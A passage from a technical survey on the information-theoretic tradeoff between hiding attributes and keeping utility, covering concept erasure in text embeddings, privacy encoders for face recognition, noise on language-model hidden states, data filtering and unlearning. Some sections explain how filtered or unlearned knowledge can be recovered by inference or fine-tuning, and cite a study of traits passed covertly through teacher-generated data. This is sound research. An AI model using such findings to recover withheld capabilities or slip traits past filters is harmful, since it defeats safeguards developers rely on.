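Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger losses in skewed samples to a biased estimate of HSIC, but the theory predicts larger losses even with exact estimates. With equally many happy and sad tweets, the gap Δ between the races' rates of happy tweets is 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the four versions. If the embeddings determined both sentiment and race, perfect erasure would lose Δ·H(S), or 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 of the 1 bit of information about sentiment. The best possible sentiment accuracy would then be 100, 90, 80 and 70 percent. DeepMoji embeddings determine neither variable, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the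 measured loss was avoidable, but the measured losses do increase in the predicted order.

The curve is also steepest near zero leakage, as in the hiring example. If every guess of race is equally reliable, guessing accuracies of 75, 65 and 55 percent correspond to leaks of 0.189, 0.066 and 0.007 bits. In the 80 percent version, sentiment accuracy falls by 52 points per bit removed as the leak drops from 0.189 to 0.066 bits, and by 106 points per bit as it drops from 0.066 to 0.007 bits.

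### Embeddings from more capable models

Akbari and colleagues repeated the Bias in Bios experiment with GPT-2, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. GPT-2's curve was close to BERT's. The Llama and DeepSeek embeddings kept more information about profession at each level of recoverable gender information. When profession labels were available, completely erasing gender from the DeepSeek embeddings caused only a mild loss of accuracy.

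The researchers attribute this to better disentanglement, meaning that more capable models represent gender and profession more separately. They suggest that the tradeoff reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a real-world link. The comparison covers only four models, which also differ in embedding size and, for BERT, in how the researchers extracted the embeddings. A better model can reduce only the avoidable part of the tax, because the unavoidable part comes from the correlation between gender and profession in the biographies, which is the same for every model.

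### Overlapping groups and unlimited embeddings

The assumption of disjoint supports fits some data. BERT embeddings of biographies predict gender with 99.4 percent accuracy before erasure, so few are ambiguous. The assumption holds exactly for one common test set of word embeddings, because its creators used the embeddings themselves to label words as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. It fits the tweets poorly. On one tweet dataset, the adversaries recovered race from unerased BERT embeddings only about 80 percent of the time. Coban and colleagues' condition implies that no encoder on a finite alphabet can reach H(X|S) when an embedding gives only partial evidence about a yes-or-no concept.

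A finite list of embeddings works for a dictionary of words but not for texts, since almost every new text has a new embedding. If a researcher treats 10,000 different comments as a group's complete list, the group's entropy is log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, and with 20,000 comments it is 14.3 bits. The ceiling then measures the sample size, and every one-to-one matching of two equally large groups attains it. To extend the method to new embeddings, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues estimate a smooth distribution from the samples. They suspect that errors in this estimate caused the slight loss of utility on word embeddings.

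*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) adapts perfect erasure functions to continuous embeddings whose groups overlap. A classifier first predicts each embedding's group. The eraser then rotates all the embeddings, finds each coordinate's percentile within the predicted group, and replaces the coordinate with the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. It repeats the rotation and replacement 70 times for the biographies and 150 times for the tweets. If the classifier were always right, every group would approach the same normal distribution, but Saillenfest shows that misclassified embeddings prevent the groups from aligning exactly.

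Many different pairings of women's embeddings with men's would give both groups the same distribution of codes. The first percentile step mostly shifts each group as a whole, so a biography tends to share its code with a similar biography from the other group. This works if gender is approximately a single direction in the embedding space. On word embeddings, MUtE preserved agreement with human judgements of similarity, but words kept only 19 percent of their nearest neighbours. With FaRM and KRaM, they kept 13 and 10 percent.

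| Eraser | Profession accuracy, biographies | Sentiment accuracy, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 55.4% | 73.3% |
| KRaM | 51.2% | 73.1% |
| MUtE | 70.2% | 71.0% |

After MUtE, neural networks predicted gender with 53.2 percent accuracy and race with 50.2 percent, both close to chance. MUtE also lowered accuracy by about 10 points on profession and 5 points on sentiment.

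### What an unsuccessful adversary shows

If a classifier predicts S from Z better than chance, Z leaks information about S, but I(S;Z) can be above zero even when a classifier fails. When Akbari and colleagues tested a single-network eraser, neural networks predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine was right about 80 percent of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of coordinates, the neural networks did as well as the support vector machine, so the information was already present when they failed.

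When one group is larger, Z can also leak information even if accuracy is at chance level. Suppose 63 percent of tweets are in Standard American English, and Z divides the tweets into two equal halves in which the shares are 51 and 75 percent. The best guess for every tweet is still Standard American English, so accuracy stays at 63 percent, but Z leaks 0.045 bits about the dialect.

In a more demanding test by Akbari and colleagues, even the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell almost to chance as erasure progressed, so the network could no longer memorise which embeddings belonged to women. The researchers argue that HSIC near zero implies independence. This is true in theory for suitable similarity functions, but they approximate the similarity function with 1,500 to 6,000 random features. Equal group averages for a finite number of features don't guarantee equal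 distributions, just as equal averages of the embedding coordinates don't.

The profession predictions also help check whether Z is independent of gender. If it were, every prediction made from Z would have the same distribution for women and men. Saillenfest reports that the gap between these distributions fell only from 0.572 to 0.391 after MUtE. Akbari and colleagues report the average gap over the 28 professions, which fell from 0.0204 to 0.0147 for BERT embeddings after Obliviator. Multiplying by 28 gives totals of 0.57 and 0.41, close to Saillenfest's figures.

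A total gap of 0.39 means that an adversary who sees only the predicted profession can guess gender correctly 60 percent of the time when there are equal numbers of women and men. With the actual proportions in Bias in Bios, the adversary would be right at least 56 percent of the time, but the network trained to predict gender from MUtE's embeddings was right only 53.2 percent of the time. That network therefore missed information about gender that was still in the embeddings. The same is true of Obliviator's adversaries, unless the reported gap comes from an intermediate stage of erasure. On one of the tweet datasets, by contrast, Obliviator reduced the average gap from 0.219 to 0.006, close to the zero that independence requires.

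These gaps also affect how to interpret the measured loss of accuracy. If women's and men's true professions differ by a total of 0.57, a perfect profession classifier must change at least 13 percent of its predictions to give both genders the same distribution. MUtE lost 10 points of accuracy but removed only about a third of the gap. For the DeepSeek embeddings, Obliviator reduced the average gap from 0.0205 to 0.0120, so more than half of it remained. The mild loss of accuracy on these embeddings may therefore partly reflect incomplete erasure, and it doesn't show that a model can hide gender completely and still predict profession almost as well.

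## Face recognition and hidden states: estimating the tradeoff in deep networks

Adversaries who fail to find gender in an erased embedding may have missed it, so a direct estimate of I(S;Z) would be more informative. The estimate could also serve as a training objective. I(S;Z) can't be computed exactly for embeddings, so researchers train on bounds instead. *Deep Variational Privacy Funnel* (Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel, 2024) applied this approach to face recognition.

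### The funnel as a training objective

The lower bound on the funnel came from the identity I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S). Since I(X;Z|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|S,Z), it follows that

I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − H(X|S) + H(X|S,Z).

A representation therefore leaks little if it holds few bits and those bits, combined with S, nearly determine X. For the parity of the four-valued source, the three terms are 1, 1 and 0 bits, so the leak is zero. H(X|S) depends only on the data, so the training objective can omit it.

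Neural networks provide upper bounds on the other two terms. An encoder network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of Z, then draws the coordinate from that normal distribution. For any reference distribution q(z),

I(X;Z) = average of D(p(z|x)‖q(z)) − D(p(z)‖q(z)).

The first term alone is an upper bound. If q is a standard normal distribution, each coordinate contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats to the first term, which is 0.82 nats when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. A classifier trained to distinguish encoder outputs from samples of q can estimate the second term.

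A decoder network that predicts X from S and Z gives an upper bound on H(X|S,Z), because its average log-loss is at least the true conditional entropy. Adding the two bounds and subtracting H(X|S) gives an upper bound on the leak. But nobody knows H(X|S) for face embeddings, so training can lower the bound without showing how many bits still leak.

Adversarial training uses a lower bound on the leak. A second network predicts S from Z, and its log-loss is at least H(S|Z), so the leak is at least H(S) minus that loss. The second network is trained to reduce its loss while the encoder is trained to increase it. Tripathy, Wang and Ishwar (2019) developed this method in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Networks*, and their networks came close to the known optimum on artificial data. The danger is that the bound can fall because the second network predicts less well, even though the leak hasn't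 changed.

Razeghi and colleagues maximise utility minus α times the leak, where α is a weight the designer chooses. Their discriminative version measures the leak with a network that predicts S, and their generative version uses the upper bound. If all the bounds were exact, the two objectives would differ only by a constant. In the published training steps of the discriminative version, the predictor shares the encoder's objective, which rewards it for failing to predict S, so it could fail even if the encoder removed no information about S.

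Limiting I(X;Z) also limits how much Z reveals about any attribute S of X, including ones the designer never thought of, because the data-processing inequality gives I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z). Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel note this in *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024), the extended version of the paper.

### Experiments on ArcFace and AdaFace

ArcFace and AdaFace are methods for training face-recognition networks that turn a photograph into an embedding of 512 numbers, with similar embeddings for photographs of the same person. Razeghi and colleagues left these networks unchanged and trained a privacy encoder on their embeddings of photographs from either Morph, which has four unevenly represented race labels, or FairFace, which has six in nearly equal numbers. A classifier could predict gender from the embeddings before encoding with more than 99 percent accuracy on Morph and about 93 percent on FairFace.

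The researchers measured utility on a third dataset, IJB-C. They set the matching threshold so that the system wrongly accepted 10 percent of pairs showing different people, then measured the share of same-person pairs it accepted. Before encoding, this match rate was 99.4 percent for an AdaFace network and 99.6 percent for an ArcFace network. Accepting pairs at random would give 10 percent.

The table has results for the discriminative version with ArcFace and a 512-coordinate Z. The last column follows from Fano's inequality. If a classifier choosing among k possible labels is wrong with probability e, then H(S|Z) is at most h(e) + e·log₂(k − 1), where h is the binary entropy.

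| Training data, attribute | α | Match rate | Accuracy on attribute | Estimated leak, bits | Least leak implied by accuracy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, gender | 0.1 | 93.8% | 91.7% | 0.680 | 0.59 |
| | 1 | 84.0% | 85.9% | 0.677 | 0.41 |
| | 10 | 61.0% | 60.5% | 0.586 | 0.03 |
| FairFace, race | 0.1 | 93.8% | 94.5% | 1.090 | 2.08 |
| | 1 | 84.0% | 91.4% | 1.005 | 1.89 |
| | 10 | 61.4% | 76.2% | 0.830 | 1.17 |
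| Morph, gender | 0.1 | 95.6% | 99.1% | 0.473 | 0.55 |
| | 1 | 83.4% | 97.0% | 0.468 | 0.43 |
| | 10 | 60.5% | 84.6% | 0.416 | 0.00 |
| Morph, race | 0.1 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 0.573 | 0.90 |
| | 1 | 83.3% | 99.7% | 0.566 | 0.90 |
| | 10 | 60.1% | 99.7% | 0.554 | 0.90 |

On Morph, the encoder hid almost nothing about race. Even at α = 10, a classifier identified race with 99.7 percent accuracy, so the encoder's output kept at least 0.90 of the 0.933 bits of information about race. The estimated leak was 0.554 bits, too low by at least 0.34 bits.

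The estimates for race on FairFace are also too low to be consistent with the accuracies, but those accuracies are doubtful. A classifier identified race in 75.3 percent of test photographs before encoding, compared with 94.5 percent after encoding at α = 0.1. Encoding can't add information about race, so either the earlier classifier must have missed much of the information in the photographs or the two tests weren't comparable.

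For gender on Morph, the figures disagree in the other direction. Razeghi and colleagues describe accuracy as approaching 50 percent as α grows, but the entropy of gender is 0.621 bits, so about 84.5 percent of the photographs show the same gender. An accuracy of 84.6 percent is therefore about what always guessing the larger group would achieve. Yet if the estimated leak of 0.416 bits were right, the best classifier would reach at least about 90 percent, because its error rate is at most half the remaining entropy in bits.

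The match rate depends on α but barely on which attribute the encoder is supposed to hide. At α = 10 it is 60 or 61 percent in all four cases, although the attributes' entropies range from 0.6 to 2.5 bits. If the drop in match rate came from the correlation between identity and the sensitive attribute, we would expect a larger drop for attributes with higher entropy. Most of the drop probably comes from noise and compression that damage the whole embedding.

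An ideal eraser would probably lose much less. It could give each woman's face the same code as a man's face, as the perfect erasure functions did for embeddings of text. The system would then only have to tell people apart as well as the original network does within one gender. This removes about one bit from an embedding that can distinguish thousands of people.

Other settings also show that these encoders were far from optimal. At α = 0.1, reducing Z to 128 coordinates raised the match rate for gender on FairFace from 93.8 to 98.0 percent and lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from 91.7 to 89.0 percent. The generative version with 512 coordinates had a match rate of 68.0 percent at α = 10, but a classifier could still predict gender with 79.5 percent accuracy.

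Small differences in match rate may not be meaningful. For ArcFace on FairFace with 256 coordinates, α = 0.1 and race as the attribute, the conference paper reports a match rate of 95.6 percent and the extended version reports 90.9 percent, though their leak estimates are identical.

### Why estimated information can be wrong

Razeghi and colleagues estimated the leak with MINE (mutual information neural estimation). A network T(s,z) learns to give high scores to real pairs of S and Z and low scores to shuffled pairs. The estimate in nats is

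average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

With unlimited samples and the best possible T, this equals I(S;Z). Any other T gives a lower value, so a network that is too small or poorly trained underestimates the leak.

With a finite sample, the estimate can also be too high. The formula subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is on average lower than the logarithm of the true average. The network may also memorise the sample. One estimate for gender on Morph before encoding was 0.622 bits, slightly above the entropy of gender, 0.621 bits, which the true value cannot exceed.

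McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a lower bound guaranteed to hold for every distribution can't grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. The reason is similar to the birthday problem. Suppose Z is an exact copy of X, so that I(X;Z) = H(X), and a researcher has 10,000 samples. If X has 10 billion equally likely values, the chance that any value appears twice is only 0.5 percent, so the sample almost always looks like one from a distribution with far more values. A lower bound valid with 99 percent confidence must therefore almost always stay below log₂(10 billion), or about 33 bits, even if the true information is thousands of bits.

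Some popular estimators have a lower maximum. In a contrastive estimator, a network picks the true partner of x from N candidates, and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates.

Variance is another difficulty, as Song and Ermon (2020) show in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*. Even with the best T, a few rare shuffled pairs dominate the average of e^T. With n shuffled pairs and I bits of true information, the relative variance of that average is at least (2^I − 1)/n. Keeping the relative standard deviation below 10 percent therefore takes at least 100 pairs for 1 bit, about 100,000 for 10 bits and about 100 billion for 30 bits.

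These limits matter much more for utility than for leakage in the face experiments. Gender has at most 1 bit and race at most 2.585 bits, so sample size alone doesn't prevent a good estimate of I(S;Z). But I(X;Z) for an embedding can be hundreds of bits, so a curve that plots both quantities may be wrong mainly along the utility axis. Razeghi and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the match rate instead.

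For a deterministic network with continuous inputs and outputs, I(X;Z) is typically infinite, because Z reveals unlimited digits of X. Adding noise to Z makes I(X;Z) finite, but its value then depends on the amount of noise added. With a finite set of inputs, any network that gives each input a different output has I(X;Z) = H(X), however hard it is to recover the input in practice.

Underestimates are the dangerous errors when measuring leakage. They can come from a weak guesser, a poorly trained estimator, or a test that uses only accuracy. V-information and the success rate of a specified attack are easier to measure because they refer to a fixed class of attackers, but an attacker outside that class may do better. HSIC is also easier to estimate, since its sampling error with n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any number of dimensions. However, HSIC isn't measured in bits and doesn't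 translate directly into an amount of lost utility.

### Adding noise to hidden states

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) uses the success rate of attacks to study language models. A hidden state is the vector a model computes for a token at one of its layers. Companies may store these vectors to save computation or to search documents. Bell cites a proof that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, so an unprotected state identifies its prompt. Here the sensitive variable S is the prompt, and Z is the hidden state of its last token plus Gaussian noise.

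The attacker sees Z, knows the shape of the noise, and tries to pick the true prompt from 50,000 candidates. Bell calls privacy moderate if the best tested attack succeeds at most half the time. Utility is moderate if the model's most likely next token stays the same at least half the time when it continues from the noisy state.

Bell tested 1,536 combinations of noise shape, noise level, model and layer, using five models with between 124 million and 14.8 billion parameters. No combination had both moderate utility, which required 50 percent agreement, and moderate privacy. There were still none when the utility requirement was lowered to 20 percent. At 10 percent there were three, all in the earliest layers of the smallest model, GPT-2 Small.

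One theoretical reason is that a fixed amount of harmless noise must be spread across many directions. Noise with covariance Σ changes the model's predictions by approximately ½·trace(FΣ) nats on average, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction of the hidden state. We can rescale the hidden state so that F is the identity, which makes the predictions equally sensitive to all d directions. If we limit the expected change to K nats, the total noise variance can be at most about 2K, so at least one direction has a variance of at most about 2K/d.

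If the rescaled states of two prompts differ by ρ in that direction, they are at least ρ√(d/2K) standard deviations apart. With ρ = 1, K = 1 and d = 4,096, this lower bound is 45 standard deviations, and an attacker choosing between the two prompts errs with probability below 10⁻¹¹¹. Spreading the noise evenly over the rescaled directions gives the best worst-case protection, but it only attains this bound.

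The theorem doesn't explain the experiment, as Bell acknowledges. It covers every difference of a given rescaled length, including ones that no pair of prompts produces. In a direction that hardly affects predictions, a rescaled difference of 1 can correspond to an enormous difference in the original hidden state. If real prompts differ much less in that direction, modest noise can hide the difference with little loss of utility. The approximation for utility also holds only for small noise, but many of the tested settings changed the predictions drastically.

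In a test on the middle layer of Mistral-7B with 500 candidate prompts, adding equal noise to every coordinate made the predictions almost useless before it made the prompt even moderately private. At one noise level, the predictions changed by 7.1 nats, meaning the probabilities of likely tokens typically fell by a factor of about 1,200, but the attacker still found the right prompt 94 percent of the time. Doubling the noise level reduced the attacker's success rate to 19 percent and increased the change in the predictions to 8.0 nats.

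How well noise protects against an attacker depends on its shape and on whether the attacker knows that shape. On Mistral-7B, Bell concentrated the noise in 128 directions that separate prompts but have little effect on predictions. An attacker who ranked candidates by ordinary distance succeeded only 7 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 95 percent for other noise shapes that affected predictions about as much. But an attacker who knew the noise shape succeeded every time, because the other 3,968 directions contained no noise.

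One noise shape, which adds more noise to coordinates where predictions are less sensitive, kept the success rate at or below 0.1 percent for all 32 tested combinations of model and layer. But it also made the models unusable, changing their predictions by an average of about 9 to 16 nats.

Access to more than one hidden state also makes an attack much stronger. Bell trained a network to reconstruct 32-token prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. Given only the last hidden state, it reconstructed none of the prompts exactly and got 7.8 percent of tokens right. A network given the hidden states of all 32 tokens reconstructed 94 percent of the prompts exactly. A defence that works for one stored vector may therefore fail when a company stores the whole sequence.

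A finer search with better estimates of F might also find better Gaussian noise. Bell estimated F for the larger models from only a few hundred prompts, although their hidden states have thousands of dimensions. In a check on three models, 128 directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the measured sensitivity in one set of 200 prompts but only 5 to 7 percent in another. Some of the noise probably landed in directions that mattered for prediction.

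### Noise on a low-dimensional summary

Bell's alternative is to release a summary of the hidden state with r coordinates, where r is much smaller than d. If independent noise with variance σ² is added to each coordinate, and the coordinates have a total variance of at most P, then

I(S;Z) ≤ (r/2)·log₂(1 + P/(rσ²)).

Suppose the signal and noise have equal variance in each coordinate, so the bound is r/2 bits. With r = 16, Z contains at most 8 bits about the prompt, while identifying one of 50,000 equally likely prompts takes 15.6 bits. Fano's inequality then implies that every attacker fails at least 42 percent of the time. For a full hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, the bound is 2,048 bits, which is more than the 15.6 needed to identify the prompt, so it gives no guarantee.

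An upper bound on leakage can be large even when the leakage is small, so the larger bound for the full state doesn't rule out moderate settings, as Bell argues it does. The comparison also assumes that the total signal grows with the number of coordinates. If P/σ² is 32 in both cases, the bound is 16 bits for 32 coordinates and only 23 bits for 4,096. A summary helps mainly by leaving out information that distinguishes prompts, and using fewer coordinates is one way to do that.

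The summary must also contain what the model needs for its predictions. Bell proves that an exact summary exists near any hidden state if the predictions depend on only r independent directions there, but nothing guarantees that r is small in an ordinary language model. Even a perfect summary leaks whatever the predictions reveal about the prompt. Bell tested a learned summary of this kind in 44 settings, and none had both moderate utility and moderate privacy.

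Bell's split-memory transformer, designed for this purpose, divides each hidden state into a narrow part that produces the predictions and a wide part that serves as memory. The memory can influence the narrow part only through a connection that starts out very weak. The predictions are therefore sensitive mainly to a few known coordinates, so a defender can add much more noise to the others. Bell reports that this model reached the region of moderate utility and privacy that no Gaussian noise had reached in the existing models.

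Bell also calculates how many times more the best-shaped noise reduces the attacker's average signal than equal noise in all directions, when both harm the model's predictions equally. The factor was 1.1 to 1.3 for an ordinary model with about 90 million parameters and 21 to 33 for a split-memory model of the same size with a 64-coordinate narrow part. This factor alone doesn't establish privacy. It was 8.3 for Qwen3-14B at its middle layer, but the best attack still succeeded every time against that noise at the tested level.

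The new design also made the model much worse at predicting text. After the same amount of training, the ordinary model had a log-loss of 4.23 nats per token and the split-memory model 6.08. This difference of 1.85 nats, or 2.67 bits, per token exists before anyone adds noise, and the utility test doesn't count it because the test compares the noisy model only with its own noise-free predictions. In models from 30 million to 1 billion parameters, the difference ranged from 1.18 to 2.15 nats and grew with model size. The privacy factor varied from 10 to 32 across three training runs of a 90-million-parameter model.

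## A toy corpus with one domain left out: what the curves predict

An embedding describes one text, but a language model's weights, W, hold what it learned from a whole corpus. A developer who doesn't want a model to know virology can ask for removal, meaning that the training corpus contains no virology texts, or for ignorance, meaning that the weights are statistically independent of S, the facts of virology. Only ignorance corresponds to the zero-leakage end of the privacy funnel, because a model trained without virology texts may still learn whatever the remaining texts reveal about S.

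An invented corpus shows how much the losses from removal and from ignorance differ. Its figures are calculated directly from the definitions, not taken from a published experiment.

### Ten thousand yes-or-no facts

Let S be 10,000 facts, each decided by an independent fair coin flip, so H(S) is 10,000 bits. Every document has 1,000 tokens. A document from the excluded domain uses 50 different facts chosen at random, so 50 of its words depend on those facts. A document from an adjacent field uses 5 facts. All other documents form the retain set, and one in 100 of them uses a single fact.

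Suppose the model has learned everything else about these documents. If its weights are independent of S, its best forecast gives each answer a probability of 50 percent, so its expected loss is 1 bit per fact. A model that knew S would have zero loss on those words. In general, ignorance of S adds at least H(D) − H(D|S) = I(S;D) bits to the expected loss on a document D, and a model that forecasts the correct average probabilities attains this minimum.

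Now suppose the developer only removes text, cutting the domain documents and, as a precaution, the adjacent ones. The model then trains on a million documents from the retain set, which contain about 10,000 mentions of facts from the domain. The chance that a particular fact never comes up is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent, so about 63 percent of the facts appear at least once. If the model memorizes every mention, I(S;W) is about 6,300 bits, even though it trained on no documents about the domain.

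| Type of document | Facts used | Extra loss from total ignorance, bits per token | Extra loss after removal, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded domain | 50 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| Adjacent field | 5 | 0.005 | 0.0018 |
| Retain set | 0.01 on average | 0.00001 | 0.000004 |

Removal becomes less effective as the corpus grows. Ten million documents contain about 100,000 mentions, which leave less than one fact unknown on average. A second filter that catches 90 percent of these stray mentions still leaves 63 percent of the facts known. To get that share below 1 percent, the filter would have to catch 99.9 percent. Adjacent documents matter even more, because each has 500 times as many mentions as the average document in the retain set. Adding 2,000 of them to the original million raises the share of known facts from 63 to 86 percent.

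*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a real case of learning from stray mentions. GPT-2, an early language model, trained on English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase, and its developers could elicit basic French from it.

Text also counts as removed only if training doesn't use it at all. Rathi and Radford compare two ways of filtering single tokens. One replaces an unwanted token with a placeholder, and the other leaves the token in place but doesn't train the model to predict it. They note that with the second method the model may still learn something about the token, because the token is still in the context when the model learns to predict the words that follow.

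A filter that judges text by its meaning can also miss information. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on number sequences generated by a teacher model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. The experiment concerns behavioural traits, not facts about a domain, but it shows that I(S;X′), the information about S in the remaining text X′, can be larger than any reader of that text would guess.

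### A one-off cost and a permanent one

If the weights never change, not knowing S adds 50 bits of loss on every domain document. A model that keeps learning incurs the one-bit loss for each fact only once. After it reads documents D₁ to Dₙ₋₁, its extra loss on Dₙ, compared with a forecaster who knows S, is I(S;Dₙ | D₁,…,Dₙ₋₁). By the chain rule for mutual information, these terms add up to I(S;D₁,…,Dₙ), which can't exceed H(S), or 10,000 bits, however many documents follow.

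| Domain documents read | Total extra loss with frozen weights, bits | Total extra loss with continued learning, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 6,330 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 9,933 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 10,000 |

The same argument applies to training after removal. Over a million retain-set documents, the missing domain texts can add at most 10,000 bits to the total training loss, or 0.00001 bits per token. With ten times as much text, the limit per token is ten times lower. Any fact that helps to predict the retain set also appears there, so a model with enough text can learn it. Unlike ignorance, removal therefore causes no permanent increase in loss on the kinds of text that stay in the corpus, including any from an adjacent field.

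The limit of H(S) bits also means that ignorance takes little data to undo. Anyone who has the weights can supply 99 percent of the facts by fine-tuning on 1,000 domain documents, a million tokens in all. A user who can't change the weights could paste 200 documents into a long prompt, supplying 63 percent of the facts for that conversation.

### Predictions for real models

The toy corpus suggests that the capability tax depends on how much the hidden information overlaps with the wanted task, as it did in the hiring example, where the tax was Δ·H(S). A model ignorant of S has an extra loss on each type of text equal to the number of bits of S that the text uses per token. The size of the domain doesn't affect this loss. If there were 20,000 facts and documents used as many of them as before, total ignorance would add the same loss per token.

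Most of the added prediction loss on wanted text should fall on adjacent fields. If adjacent documents make up 2 percent of wanted text in the toy corpus, they account for 91 percent of the total added loss. The average over all wanted text is only 0.00011 bits per token, so a loss that specialists in the adjacent field would notice could easily fail to show up on a general benchmark.

A small extra loss on an adjacent field can also mean that the model isn't ignorant of the domain. In the toy corpus, removal leaves the extra loss on every type of text at 37 percent of its full value, because the model has learned 63 percent of the facts. A developer may accept this if the facts that adjacent fields need are harmless. Suppose adjacent documents use only 1,000 of the 10,000 facts. A model that knows just those has no extra loss on the adjacent field, but it still has 90 percent of the extra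 loss on the domain. The first 1,000 bits of leakage then recover all the adjacent utility, so the curve is again steepest near zero leakage. If adjacent documents use every fact equally often, the curve is a straight line and no choice of facts is better than another.

Removing a domain should work worst where the rest of the text implies its facts. The toy corpus understates this problem. Its facts are independent, so a model can't work out a fact that no document mentions, whereas real facts often follow from other facts.

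### Inferring facts that no document states

A model does out-of-context reasoning when it combines information from separate training documents without seeing them in its prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

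Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a fact that its training data never state. They gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, which gave its distance and direction from known places at least 2,000 kilometres away. The distances included some random error. The statements identify the city only when combined. When asked directly, the model named the right city 56 percent of the time. It also gave a 57 percent probability to the city's typical food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

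An experiment by Treutlein and colleagues shows how small the individual hints can be. They trained models on single flips of a coin that lands heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time. If both kinds of coin are equally likely, one flip contains less than 0.01 bits about which kind it is, and they calculate that telling them apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. From the probabilities a trained model gave to the two answers, they could tell which coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 runs with GPT-3.5 and all 8 runs with GPT-4. No single flip would contain enough information to justify its removal by a filter that examines documents one at a time.

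The models were less reliable when the hidden structure was more complex. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, they could state simple functions such as x + 14, but they did poorly when the outputs came from an unannounced mixture of two functions. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous in this way. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems.

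All these experiments fine-tuned models on data made for the purpose. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, came closer to ordinary training. They invented eight entities and their properties, arranged the entities in a family tree of categories, and mixed sentences about them into the normal training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The invented facts made up 2 to 4 percent of the tokens. One property appeared with only one entity. For that entity's closest relative, the models still gave this property a higher probability than properties from other categories. The difference vanished when the researchers removed the properties that members of a category shared, so the inference came from the shared structure.

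Unexpectedly, larger models made weaker inferences of this kind when trained on the same invented data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact quickly, so it has less need to compress the facts into categories. Models that trained longer on ordinary text before training on the invented facts made stronger inferences. Frontier models are larger and train on far more text, so these results don't settle whether they infer withheld facts more readily.

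### Hiding a single fact

Research on unlearning, which removes specific knowledge from a trained model, draws a similar distinction between removal and ignorance. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) calls unlearning superficial if the model loses a fact but could still deduce it from facts it keeps. In one of the paper's examples, a model should forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it still knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, it can easily recover the fact. Deep unlearning therefore has to remove at least one of the two supporting facts as well.

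Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 700 facts about 100 fictitious people. When used to hide a single fact, the methods either left enough other facts to deduce it or removed more than 20 percent of the irrelevant facts. The researchers did not count facts that had to be removed to hide the target as irrelevant, so all of that loss was avoidable.

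In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) look for the least a model must give up to hide a fact. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that imply the target. It weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, then finds the set with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. This is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly.

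In their example from the Harry Potter novels, a model should forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. It could infer this from the fact that both are children of Arthur, or that both are children of Molly. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 and 0.6 in the two facts about Arthur, and 0.8 and 0.7 in the two about Molly. Removing the less certain fact about each parent blocks both inferences with the smallest total loss of confidence, 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. In general, if a target fact follows from k chains that have no fact in common, hiding it means losing at least k other facts.

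Wang and colleagues tested the method on two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. They report that it hides facts more deeply than deleting the target alone, and does less damage than deleting every supporting fact. However, the cut leaves intact any chain that the search misses. Confidence is also a crude measure of a fact's value, since a model may be unsure of a fact that many tasks depend on.

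Measurements on real-world facts show the same conflict between hiding a fact and keeping related ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that when a model kept at least 80 percent of the facts about nearby entities, the facts that support the unlearned one also stayed largely intact. In one case, a model's confidence that the architecture firm B+H had created Brookfield Place in Toronto fell sharply. Another language model could still infer this from two surviving facts: B+H is known for its work for Brookfield Office Properties, and that company owns Brookfield Place.

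A fact's entanglement with a model's other knowledge may affect recall and inference differently. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) studied two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models recalled a fact more often the more entangled it was, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Shah and colleagues report that this relationship reversed after unlearning. Entanglement therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can still recall a fact after unlearning, though the model may still be able to infer an entangled fact it can't recall.

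### Information in the weights after forgetting

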